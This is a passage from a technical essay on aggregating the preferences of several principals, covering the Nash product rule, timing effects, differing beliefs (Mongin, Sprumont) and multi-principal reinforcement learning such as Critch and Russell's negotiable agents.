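Garrabrant illustrates the violation with a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so they favour Boston. Then he learns he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and she would like it about as much as Boston. They now plan to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

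Suppose that the wife's and husband's gains are (4,2) in Atlanta, (2,5) in Boston and (2,10) in California. Boston has a higher product than Atlanta, 10 against 8. But if there is an 80 per cent chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives expected gains of 2.4 and 8.4, with a product of 20.16, while falling back on Boston gives 2 and 9, with a product of 18. The husband already expects so much from California that choosing Boston over Atlanta raises his expected gain by only 7 per cent, while choosing Atlanta over Boston raises his wife's by 20 per cent.

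If the job falls through, somebody could offer the couple a move to Boston for a small fee. If they considered only the two remaining cities, they would accept, and so pay to carry out the plan they had ranked lower. Garrabrant says they should refuse and keep to the original plan. *unpacking geometric rationality* infers that such an agent must remember which lottery it is carrying out, instead of treating each decision in isolation. The essay also concedes that nobody can prove that giving up independence is right, and recommends comparing what the two kinds of agent would do and judging which seems wiser.

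One can accept the couple's plan without accepting a new theory of rationality. A group may use a voting procedure because it is fair or because its members will consent to it, without treating the result as the preference of a single rational mind. People who disagree can use the product rule in the same way. Its violations of independence would then not be evidence against the axiom as a standard for individuals. Garrabrant goes further than the case for using the product on behalf of several principals requires. He rejects independence as a requirement of rationality and applies his approach to single people, whom he treats as having several competing sets of preferences.

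The rule relies on each principal satisfying independence, because only then does an expected gain represent what the principal prefers. This matters when a principal is itself a group that decides by multiplying its members' expected gains. As *unpacking geometric rationality* notes, such a group has no utility function. Suppose a group of two chooses between a sure gain of 0.4 for each member and a coin toss that gives one member 1 and the other 0. Each member prefers the toss, which has an expected gain of 0.5, and so does the group, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is more than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But a decision-maker who treats the product of the members' gains as the group's utility, and averages it over the two results, gets 0 for the toss and wrongly concludes that the group prefers the sure option. If the decision-maker enters the two members into the product as separate principals, the guarantee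 applies to them again.

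## Choosing when to apply the rule: once for a whole policy, or case by case

The guarantee for the product of expectations holds when the decision-maker applies the rule once, to a complete policy that specifies an action for every state, but not when they wait for new information and then maximise the product afresh.

Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, the choice is between (9,1) and (4,4). In the second, it is between (1,9) and (4,4). There are four possible policies.

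| Choice in the first state | Choice in the second state | Expected gains | Product of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) | 16 |
| (9,1) | (4,4) | (6.5,2.5) | 16.25 |
| (4,4) | (1,9) | (2.5,6.5) | 16.25 |
| (9,1) | (1,9) | (5,5) | 25 |

A decision-maker who fixes the policy in advance picks the last row. One who waits to learn the state compares a product of 16 with a product of 9 and takes (4,4) in each state. Each principal's expected gain is then 4 instead of 5, and this policy has the lowest product in the table.

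Once the state is known, the decision-maker has nothing left to average and multiplies the gains within that state, as the ex post rules do. Each of those rules averages a score that rises with the product in each state, and a choice in one state doesn't affect the score in another, so the best policy under any of them takes the largest product in every state. This holds whether the decision-maker fixes the policy in advance or waits to learn the state. The ex post rules are consistent over time in this example, but only because they choose the policy that both principals disfavour from the start.

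Lotteries reduce the loss but don't remove it. In the first state, the best lottery gives (9,1) with probability 4/15 and (4,4) otherwise. The expected gains are 5.33 and 3.2, with a product of 17.07. With the mirror-image lottery in the second state, each principal expects about 4.27 before the state is known, still less than 5.

### The same loss across separate issues

The same loss can occur without uncertainty. Suppose both choices are certain to come up, one after the other, and each principal's gains from the two issues add up. Maximising the product on each issue separately yields (4,4) twice, for totals of (8,8). Choosing (9,1) on the first issue and (1,9) on the second yields (10,10). Both principals would accept a bad result on one issue in return for a very good one on the other, but deciding each issue separately rules out this exchange.

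Keeping a running total doesn't fix this. After choosing (4,4) on the first issue, a decision-maker who counts those gains compares totals of (8,8) and (5,13). Their products are 64 and 65, so the decision-maker chooses (1,9) on the second issue, and the first principal ends up with a total of 5. To reach (10,10), the decision-maker has to anticipate the second issue when deciding the first.

The ex post rules have this problem too. They multiply together the principals' total gains in each state, so if several decisions contribute to those totals, applying the rule to each decision separately can lower the score.

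### Rules that give the same result early or late

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied functions that select a point from every convex set of available utilities. Let S be the set available in one state, T the set available in another, and λ the probability of the first state. Someone who decides in advance chooses from the combined set λS + (1 − λ)T, which contains the expected utilities of every possible plan. A choice function F is linear if

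F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T).

If a social choice function is linear, everybody's expected utility is the same whether the choice comes before or after the uncertainty resolves. Myerson proved that a linear function that satisfies Pareto optimality must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights for every set of feasible utility allocations.

Fixed weights remove the timing problem because the weighted sum of expected utilities is the average of the weighted sums in the states. The best plan therefore consists of the best choice in each state, with ties the only complication. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that the linear choice functions that never pick an option worse for everyone are exactly the utilitarian ones with an "egalitarian tie-breaking".

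Myerson's second theorem replaces the equality with a weaker condition, concavity, which requires that deciding early give each person at least as much as deciding later. The only functions that satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives (Nash's second condition) are utilitarian ones and egalitarian ones, which equalise people's gains. The product rule satisfies the last two conditions but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so under it deciding early must sometimes leave a principal worse off.

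Suppose that in one of two equally likely states the only option is (7,1), while in the other the principals can divide 10 units of utility as they like. A decision-maker who waits to learn the state divides the 10 units equally, so the expected gains are (6,3). One who plans in advance assigns 2 units to the first principal and 8 to the second, because the resulting expected gains of (4.5,4.5) have the largest product. The first principal would therefore prefer to wait and the second would prefer to decide in advance, so either choice of timing favours one principal over the other.

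Some economists have used conditions about timing or randomising to argue for relative utilitarianism, which adds utilities after setting each person's best outcome to 1. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives it from Nash's conditions by replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives the same rule by combining other standard axioms with the requirement that randomising make nobody strictly better or worse off. Nash's solution violates this requirement because it can favour a coin toss over both of its results.

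Like the product, relative utilitarianism doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility. But it avoids the loss in the opening example only if the decision-maker sets the scale once for the whole policy. If they rescale in each state so that each principal's best available gain is 1, (9,1) scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 in the first state and (4,4) scores 4/9 + 1 = 1.44, so they again choose (4,4) in both states. Each principal's best expected gain over complete policies is 6.5. On that scale, the policy worth (5,5) scores 1.54 and the policy worth (4,4) scores 1.23.

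### Settling before the fallback is known

Sometimes the available options are known but the zero point is not. For example, two parties may be able to settle now or wait until they learn how each would fare without an agreement. Thomson and Chun examined this problem in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1990), and for Nash's solution in particular in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (1990). A central condition in this work is disagreement point concavity, which requires that every party like settling immediately, on the basis of expected payoffs, at least as much as waiting for the uncertainty to resolve (Bossert and Peters, *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, 1999).

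If two parties are dividing a fixed total of utility, Nash's solution gives each the same expected utility whether they settle before or after learning their fallbacks. Suppose the total is 10, and each party is equally likely to be the one with a fallback worth 6, while the other has nothing. If they wait to find out, the party with the fallback gets 6 plus half of the remaining 4, which is 8, and the other gets 2, so each expects 5. If they settle now, each has an expected fallback of 3 and gets that plus half of the remaining 4, which is also 5.

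The timing can matter when total utility depends on how the parties divide it. Suppose the available utilities are all the non-negative pairs (u₁, u₂) with 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 18 and u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 18. The table gives Nash's solution for several fallbacks.

| Fallbacks of the two parties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | (6,6) |
| (3,0) | (6,6) |
| (3,3) | (6,6) |
| (6,0) | (7.5,3) |
| (0,6) | (3,7.5) |

If the fallbacks are equally likely to be (6,0) or (0,6), each party expects 5.25 from waiting. Settling now, with expected fallbacks of (3,3), gives each of them 6, so both prefer to settle. But if the fallbacks are equally likely to be (0,0) or (6,0), waiting gives expected utilities of (6.75,4.5), while settling now, with expected fallbacks of (3,0), gives (6,6). The first party then prefers to wait, so Nash's solution violates disagreement point concavity, even though settling early sometimes benefits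 both parties.

The condition also assumes that the parties care about averages. Bossert and Peters instead considered parties who judge an uncertain agreement by the smallest gain it might give them over their fallback. With fallbacks of (6,0) or (0,6), Nash's solution gives each party a gain of 1.5 in one case and 3 in the other. An agreement to equalise the gains would give them (8,2) or (2,8), a gain of 2 each in either case. Such parties would prefer equal gains, although this lowers their expected utility from 5.25 to 5.

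Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, used conditions of this kind to derive a family of solutions that includes both Nash's solution and the egalitarian one.

### Why not toss the coin again?

Fixing a policy in advance also creates a difficulty, because the policy can prescribe an outcome that the rule would not choose once the state is known. In the first state of the opening example, the policy prescribes (9,1), with a product of 9, although (4,4), with a product of 16, is available. The second principal would get 1 instead of 4, and so has an obvious reason to ask the decision-maker to apply the rule again.

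The same happens with Diamond's coin toss. Whichever way the coin lands, tossing again has a larger product than accepting the result, so nobody ever receives the prize.

Epstein and Segal (1992) answer this objection in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. They count Harsanyi and the philosopher John Broome among those who have disputed the case for randomising social decisions. In their view, the endless tossing results from an assumption that the economist Peter Hammond called consequentialism, under which the ranking of what can still happen doesn't depend on what might have happened instead. As Hammond noted, this assumption rules out ex ante fairness. Under it, a person who had an even chance and lost is treated exactly like a person who never had a chance.

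Epstein and Segal propose that later choices should depend on what people risked earlier. Suppose the original plan led to a prospect q with probability α and to the present choice otherwise, and that q did not happen. The decision-maker should now rank the remaining options as the original rule ranked the complete plans that contained them. For the product of expectations, this means maximising

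(g₁ + k₁) × (g₂ + k₂) × … × (gₙ + kₙ), where kᵢ = qᵢ × α/(1 − α),

and qᵢ is what principal i expected to gain from q. The updated rule is still a product, but each principal's zero point moves down by kᵢ.

After the first coin toss, α is 1/2. If the first person has won, q would have given (0,1), so k is (0,1). Accepting the result scores (1 + 0) × (0 + 1) = 1, while tossing again scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the decision-maker hands over the prize. In the first state of the opening example, k is (1,9), so (9,1) scores 100 and (4,4) scores 65.

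Epstein and Segal's example involves one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner then gets 12 and the loser 2, so each expects 7. But if the decision-maker maximises the ordinary product after the toss, they give both units of money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. People who foresaw this would expect only 6.5 each. Under the updated rule, k is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser, so the original plan scores 14 × 14 = 196, while giving the loser all the money scores 12 × 15 = 180.

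The updated rule resembles a weighted sum when the present choice is a small part of the whole policy. Suppose k is 50 for each of two principals. The rule then scores gains of (9,1) at 3,009, (4,4) at 2,916 and (5.1,5.1) at about 3,036. Adding the gains gives 10, 8 and 10.2, which ranks the options in the same order. A health department that fixes a policy for hundreds of similar cases may therefore look almost utilitarian in any one of them, because the balance between principals comes from the policy as a whole.

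A decision-maker who ignores the result of an inconvenient draw also loses credibility. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because a lot guards against partiality. But it does so only if the result is final, since anyone allowed to order another draw can keep drawing until a favoured passenger is safe.

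Epstein and Segal's theorem supports the product as a representation of social preferences only when there are two principals. Besides a Pareto condition and continuity, it uses two conditions on lotteries that society considers equally good. If people disagree about which of two such lotteries is better for them, a mixture that gives each lottery an equal chance must be strictly better than either. And a mixture with probabilities of one third and two thirds must be as good as the mixture with those probabilities swapped. Social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The product of two positive gains is quadratic, but the product of three is not, and it violates the condition on swapped probabilities. For example, gains of (4,1,1) and (1,2,2) both have a product of 4, but a mixture of them has a product of about 5.56 if the chance of (4,1,1) is one third,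 and about 5.33 if it is two thirds. The updating formula still works for any number of principals.

Deciding when the policy begins is harder. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people different talents. Epstein and Segal reply that if nature has already tossed a coin, tossing another may make things worse. But they don't specify the starting date or people's weights on that date, which determine whether earlier luck counts. Once the first state has occurred, the first principal gains if the policy is dated from before the news, and the second gains if it is dated from after.

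The decision-maker should therefore settle and record the date before anyone knows whom it will favour. Forgone chances must also have been real, because someone who can invent them can justify almost any imbalance. Principals who never agreed on the probabilities will disagree about how much each of them risked, and later evidence may change how those risks look.

### Software that serves several users

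Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same choice when they train software on a separate reward signal for each user. They call the ex post objective the expected scalarised return and the ex ante objective the scalarised expected return, where scalarising means combining the rewards into a single number. Kim and colleagues report that the choice between them depends on how often the policy will run, which amounts to asking whether the users will experience one case or the whole policy.

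Software that maximises the ex post objective can't treat each step of a run separately. Fan and colleagues show this with an example in which one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The software then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to everybody else. If it records who received the first reward, it can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is always 1. A policy that depends only on the current situation can't distinguish that user from the others, so it leaves out the right one with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so the expected geometric mean is 1/n.

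Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, gives the software such a memory. Ordinary Q-learning builds a table that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Welfare Q-Learning stores a separate estimate for each user. At each step it adds each user's estimate to the reward that user has already received, then chooses the action with the highest geometric mean of these totals. Its table updates, however, assume that later choices will maximise the geometric mean of future rewards alone.

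For the two issues from earlier, ignoring any discount on later rewards, the table predicts that (4,4) will follow on the second issue. Choosing (9,1) first therefore gives predicted totals of (13,5), with a product of 65, while choosing (4,4) first gives (8,8), with a product of 64. The algorithm chooses (9,1). On the second issue it takes the running total into account, picks (1,9) and reaches (10,10), which is better than the predicted totals. But if the even option on both issues is (4.1,4.1), the predicted products are 66.81 for choosing (9,1) first and 67.24 for choosing the even option first. The algorithm then chooses the even option twice and ends with (8.2,8.2), although choosing (9,1) and then (1,9) would still give (10,10).

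Fan and colleagues proved that the table's estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is the best one. They also proved that the best expected geometric mean is hard even to approximate, including in problems where a table can hold a value for every situation and action. Their proof uses such a problem, with one situation for each indivisible item and one action for each user who might receive it.

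Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest average geometric mean of the methods tested in each of two simulated grid worlds, over 50 runs. In one, a taxi served passengers on several routes. In the other, the software collected gold, gems and swords. In the taxi world, maximising the best weighted sum of rewards produced the largest total but the lowest geometric mean, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. A version that used the same table as Welfare Q-Learning but ignored past rewards also did worse there. These comparisons support keeping a running total of past rewards, but they don't show how close the algorithm came to the best possible policy. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

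Kim and colleagues (2025) address a different uncertainty, about which welfare function to use. Their range of functions runs from the smallest reward, through the geometric mean, to the ordinary average. Their algorithm produces a small set of policies such that, for every function in the range, at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction of the best attainable score. In a healthcare programme that had to decide which beneficiaries to contact on a limited budget, three policies were enough to achieve 60 per cent. The method works for both the ex ante and the ex post objective, but the decision-maker has to choose between them first. It also requires a way to find the best policy for any single function, so it doesn't remove the difficulty that Fan and colleagues identified.

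## Handling principals who assign different probabilities

So far the principals have assigned the same probabilities to outcomes. If they disagree, the choice of whose probabilities to use affects both a principal's expected gain and whether an option counts as unanimously disfavoured.

Suppose a bet gives two principals gains of (9,1) if a certain event happens and (1,9) if it doesn't. The alternative is a sure (6,6). The first principal gives the event a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 from the bet.

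| Probability of the event | First principal's expected gain from the bet | Second principal's expected gain from the bet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each principal's own | 8.2 | 8.2 | 67.24 |
| 0.9 for both | 8.2 | 1.8 | 14.76 |
| 0.625 for both | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.5 for both | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.375 for both | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The sure option has a product of 36 in every row. A decision-maker who gives the event a probability of 0.5 therefore takes the sure option, although both principals prefer the bet. The decision-maker would take the bet if it used each principal's own probabilities.

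At a shared probability p, the first principal expects 1 + 8p from the bet and the second expects 9 − 8p. When p is between 0.375 and 0.625, both figures are below the 6 that each would get from the sure option, so the bet is worse for both. Outside that range, one of them would prefer the bet. No shared probability makes the bet better for both, because their expected gains from it always add up to 10, against 12 for the sure option.

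The three ex post rules select the sure option regardless of the probabilities, because the bet's gains multiply to 9 in either state. The product of expectations becomes two rules, depending on whether the decision-maker uses their own probabilities or those of the principals. Only the second rule guarantees that the decision-maker never chooses an option when all the principals prefer another by their own probabilities.

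### Why one set of beliefs can't satisfy everybody

In 1995 the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved that the conflict is general. Mongin and Pivato state his result for two people and an observer who ranks options for society. Suppose that

1. each person's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, so each maximises expected utility using their own probabilities;
2. the observer's preferences satisfy the same axioms;
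3. the observer respects unanimous preferences; and
4. the two people rank at least one pair of options the same way.

If the two people's utility functions differ by more than their zeros and units, their probabilities must then be identical.

A case with two states, s and t, shows why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting unanimity makes the observer's utility a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Call the weights a and b. Each state contributes its own part to this sum:

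a × p₁(s) × u₁ + b × p₂(s) × u₂ from state s, and

a × p₁(t) × u₁ + b × p₂(t) × u₂ from state t,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two people's probabilities, and u₁ and u₂ are their utilities for the outcome in that state. Savage's axioms require the observer to value an outcome in the same way whichever state it occurs in. The weight on u₁ relative to u₂ must therefore be the same in both lines, so p₁(s)/p₂(s) = p₁(t)/p₂(t). Since each person's probabilities add up to 1, the two people must have the same probabilities.

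With equal weights and the beliefs in the betting example, the first principal's utility would count nine times as much as the second's if the event happened, and one ninth as much if it didn't. No single set of values combined with a single probability produces that pattern.

If the two people have the same utility function, the observer can satisfy all the assumptions by averaging their probabilities. Otherwise, as Sprumont summarises the result, a rule that gives society a Savage preference and respects unanimous indifference must in most cases adopt one person's preferences.

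Relaxing the axioms doesn't help much. According to Mongin and Pivato, the contradiction remains even if statewise dominance replaces Savage's axiom P2. It disappears if the observer may value outcomes differently in different states, but then the observer's preferences no longer determine a unique probability that could be treated as the observer's belief. The product of expectations avoids the contradiction by violating the second assumption, which it violates even when the principals agree on all probabilities. Anyone who already accepts that violation needs no further reason to give up the assumption in order to use the principals' own probabilities.

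### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin responded to his theorem by questioning whether society should respect this kind of agreement, which he called "spurious unanimity" in 1997. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, retell his example of a government considering a bridge between an island and the mainland. Nobody knows which way most of the traffic will flow. The islanders expect and prefer that it flow towards the mainland, while the mainlanders expect and prefer the opposite. Both groups support the bridge, but they disagree about which way most traffic will flow and which way it should. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler later gave the example of two people who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win.

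An agreement can be robust even when people reach it for opposite reasons. In a numerical example from Mongin and Pivato's handbook chapter, an option gives one person 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and gives another person the reverse. They assign the first state probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, so each expects 8, and both prefer the option to a sure zero. Mongin and Pivato describe this as two disagreements cancelling out. But each person would still expect 5 if both gave each state a probability of 0.5, and 2 if they swapped beliefs. Their agreement therefore doesn't depend on their different beliefs, unlike the agreement in the betting example, where swapping beliefs would cut each principal's expected gain from 8.2 to 1.8, below the sure 6.

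Sprumont defends respect for unanimity on different grounds, arguing that the probabilities Savage's theory infers from choices may reflect more than a person's view of what is likely. In his example, a man whose wife is gravely ill may think her death very likely but give it little weight in his choices, because he wouldn't enjoy life without her. Such a weight can't be mistaken in the way a forecast can. Sprumont accepts that respecting unanimity is problematic when people really disagree about what is likely. His defence therefore gives little support to respecting unanimity about a bet on, say, the result of a medical trial, where at least one of two principals who confidently disagree must be badly calibrated or poorly informed.

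### Respecting only agreement about known odds

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a weaker Pareto condition in 2004. It requires society to follow a unanimous preference only when the options' results depend solely on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. It covers a coin toss that everyone considers fair, but not the duel or the bet on the disputed event.

Mongin and Pivato report that if society and its members all satisfy Savage's axioms, this condition requires society's utility for outcomes to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for each event to be a weighted average of individual probabilities. In the betting example, weighting the beliefs equally gives the event a probability of 0.5, the same probability that the decision-maker who took the sure option used.

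The ex post rules still fail under the weaker condition. The principals agree about the coin that decides the Losing gamble, so the expected product violates the condition when it ranks that gamble above Sure. A decision-maker can instead average the principals' probabilities, use the average to calculate each principal's expected gain, and multiply those gains together. Whenever the principals agree on the odds, the average equals their common figure, so this version of the product rule follows their unanimous preference. In the betting example it chooses the sure option. It still violates Savage's axioms, so it need not add up utilities.

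Averaging people's probabilities can give badly wrong results when they have different information. Mongin and Pivato describe a card drawn from a pack that contains one joker. Alice and Bob share the winnings of whichever bet they make, so they have the same utilities. One bet pays if the card is from a suit, and the other pays if it is the joker. At first both give the joker a probability of about 0.02. Then Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red.

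| | Red suit | Joker | Black suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's new probability | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's new probability | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both still prefer to bet on a suit and agree that the joker has a probability of 0.04, so even the weaker condition requires society to agree with them. But the card must be the joker, because it is neither black nor red. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. They answer the possible objection that the condition applies only to beliefs people hold before they receive private information by arguing that this distinction is partly a matter of convention, since most beliefs that matter for policy already reflect some information.

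The product rule goes wrong in the same way here, whether it uses the average of the principals' probabilities or each principal's own. A decision-maker who can ask the principals for their evidence should do so before combining their beliefs.

### Sprumont's belief-weighted product

Sprumont keeps the full Pareto condition and drops the requirement that society satisfy Savage's axioms. His rule gives an option x the score

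E₁[g₁(x)]^γ₁ × E₂[g₂(x)]^γ₂ × … × Eₙ[gₙ(x)]^γₙ.

Here Eᵢ is the average under principal i's own probabilities, and gᵢ is the gain over that principal's own worst relevant outcome. The weights γ₁ to γₙ are never negative and add up to 1. They may depend on all the principals' beliefs, but not on their utilities. In the betting example, both principals expect 8.2 from the bet, so it scores 8.2 whatever the weights, and the sure option scores 6.

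Sprumont derives the rule from three axioms:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option, so does society, and if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.
- Independence of harmless expansions: adding an outcome that nobody finds worse than their original worst outcome doesn't change how society ranks the original options.
- Continuity: suppose a series of options gives everyone expected utilities that approach those of x. If society ranks every option in the series at least as high as y, it ranks x at least as high as y, and likewise with "at least as low".

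The proof runs as follows.

1. The names of outcomes don't matter. Give every outcome a copy that everyone likes exactly as much. Adding the copies is harmless, and unanimous indifference makes each option as good as the version built from copies. The copied options must therefore rank in the same order as the originals, even after the original outcomes are gone.
2. For a given list of beliefs, only expected gains matter. If two problems contain options with the same expected gains, merge the problems. Everybody's worst outcome has a gain of zero in both, so the merger is harmless, and unanimous indifference then links the matching options.
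3. The units don't matter either, because rescaling one person's gains leaves that person's preferences unchanged.
4. These properties force a product. For positive gains, take logarithms, which turn multiplication by a constant into the addition of a constant. Society's ranking of two lists of gains then depends only on the differences between their logarithms. Given continuity and the Pareto condition, lists that are equally good must lie on parallel planes, so society ranks options by a weighted sum of logarithms, which is the logarithm of a weighted product. Sprumont relies on a 1976 theorem by Osborne for this step, which also covers gains of zero.
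5. Steps 2 to 4 hold one list of beliefs fixed, so the weights can differ from one list to another.

The three axioms allow almost any weights, including a rule that gives all the weight to one person. Sprumont considers two more axioms. Anonymity means that swapping people's names doesn't affect the ranking, so people with the same beliefs get the same weight. State neutrality means that relabelling the states changes only the labels, so the weights can't depend on which events people consider likely. If the principals' beliefs in the betting example are mirror images, the two axioms together give them equal weights.

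State neutrality prevents a decision-maker from giving more weight to principals whose forecasts fit the evidence. Dropping this condition would allow that, but the weight would apply to a principal's whole expected gain, so principals with better forecasts would also have more influence over whose interests the decision-maker serves.

### Likelihoods that aren't probabilities

Suppose all principals share the same worst outcome and all prefer a second outcome to it. A decision-maker chooses one of two events, and the principals get the better outcome if that event happens and the worst if it doesn't. The choice shows which event the rule treats as more likely. Each principal's expected gain is the probability they give the event multiplied by their gain from the better outcome. That second factor is the same for both events, so with equal weights the rule ranks events by the product of the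 principals' probabilities.

This product is generally not a probability. Suppose exactly one of three events, E, F and G, will happen.

| Event | First principal's probability | Second principal's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| G | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| E or G | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| F or G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The rule treats E as more likely than F, but "E or G" as less likely than "F or G". No probability assignment could produce this order, because adding the probability of G to both sides would leave E ahead. A single principal can also veto an event by giving it a probability of zero. The product is then zero however confident the others are, so preparing for the event adds no value under the rule.

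Sprumont adds that people's choices may reveal no common belief. If two principals have opposite beliefs and opposite tastes, as in the duel, the rule can rank every option exactly as it would for two people who agree about everything. But no outcome is bad for both principals, so a social belief can't be inferred.

### Priorities that shift with the evidence

A decision-maker who uses the principals' own probabilities also has to decide what to do as evidence comes in. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for two principals over a series of steps. Each principal has a utility function and a model of how the world works and what the agent will observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives both principals a higher expected utility, each according to their own model.

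In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 27, while an even split gives each only 20.

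A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's utility has a weight of r and Bob's has 1 − r, the robot gives the whole cake to Bob when r is below 1/3, splits it when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice when r is above 2/3, whatever the cake's colour. At the two borderline weights, the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but either Alice or Bob would still expect a utility of at most 20.

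Critch and Russell's theorem describes how the weights have to change. Because the agent can choose at random between whole policies, the available pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights. Each expected utility is an average over what the agent might observe, so the sum splits into a separate part for each history of observations h. After that history, the agent must maximise

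w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h],

where Pᵢ(h) is the probability that principal i's model gave to those observations, given the agent's actions. The agent keeps using each principal's own updated beliefs to judge what is good for that principal. But it shifts priority towards the principal who better predicted what it has seen. After a red cake, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the cake. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

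Small differences in how well the principals predict can lead to large differences in their weights. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and the first assigns each of 20 observations a probability of 0.6, given the earlier ones, while the second assigns each 0.5. The first principal's weight is then about 38 times the second's. A principal who assigned zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all weight. Both principals would have accepted these terms at the start, since each expected to be the better forecaster.

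The theorem does not specify the starting weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that a policy that ignores one player entirely is also Pareto-optimal, and that some Pareto-optimal policies leave a player worse off than no agreement would. Maximising the product of expectations can determine the weights by selecting one point on the frontier among policies that give nobody an expected loss. The starting weights are again 1 divided by each principal's expected gain. For the cake, this method selects the bet on the colour, which has a product of 729, compared with 400 for an even split.

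As with shared probabilities, the decision-maker has to keep to the chosen policy instead of maximising the product again after each observation. If (6,6) is still available once the opening bet is settled, its product is 36, compared with 9 for either result of the bet, but switching would give each principal 6 instead of the 8.2 that each expected. Epstein and Segal's method of adding forgone chances to the gains still works if it uses each principal's own probabilities to calculate what they gave up. When the event happens, the first principal has given up a 10 per cent chance of 1, which adds 0.11 to that principal's gain. The second has given up what they saw as a 90 per cent chance of 9, which adds 81. The original plan then scores 9.11 × 82 = 747, and switching scores 6.11 × 87 = 532.

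### The losing principal

Desai, Critch and Russell built such an agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. Their agent moved across a simulated frozen lake that had a separate goal for each principal. One principal believed every move would succeed, and the other believed each move had a 20 per cent chance of failing. Each successful move therefore raised the first principal's relative weight by a quarter.

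When moves in fact always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal, but turned towards the first principal's after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, the first move failed, and the agent went to the second principal's goal because the first principal had considered a failure impossible. These runs confirm that the agent behaves as the theorem predicts in a simple world, but they don't test whether real principals would accept the result.

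Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step by simulating the rest of the run 100 times under that principal's model. The second principal's expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away, and the first principal's collapsed after the failed move. A principal who has lost the bet may want to end the cooperation, so the agreement has to keep binding both sides after that point.

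The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. This would prevent the mistake with the joker, because Alice would see that Bob had ruled out a red card. But Critch notes that if Bob has evidence Alice lacks, she may want to trade some control over the machine for it, and the theorem doesn't cover that exchange.

Critch also warns that principals may misreport their beliefs. Under the product rule, a principal can gain by feigning pessimism. Suppose the principals can divide 10 units of utility as they like in either state, and their true probabilities for the event are again 0.9 and 0.1. If both are honest, the first gets everything if the event happens and the second gets everything if it doesn't, so each expects 9 units. If the first claims to give the event a probability of only 0.2, their expected gain from that arrangement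 appears to be just 2, so the rule also gives them 3.75 units if the event doesn't happen. The first principal's true expected gain rises to 9.375, while the second's falls to 5.625.

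## Judging when a unanimous preference may be overridden, and how to repair the rule

When principals hold different beliefs, their agreement may rest on somebody's mistake. Some economists and philosophers would override a unanimous preference even when everybody agrees on the probabilities. They argue that an option can look good to each person beforehand and still be certain to turn out badly for the group.

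### Worse whatever happens

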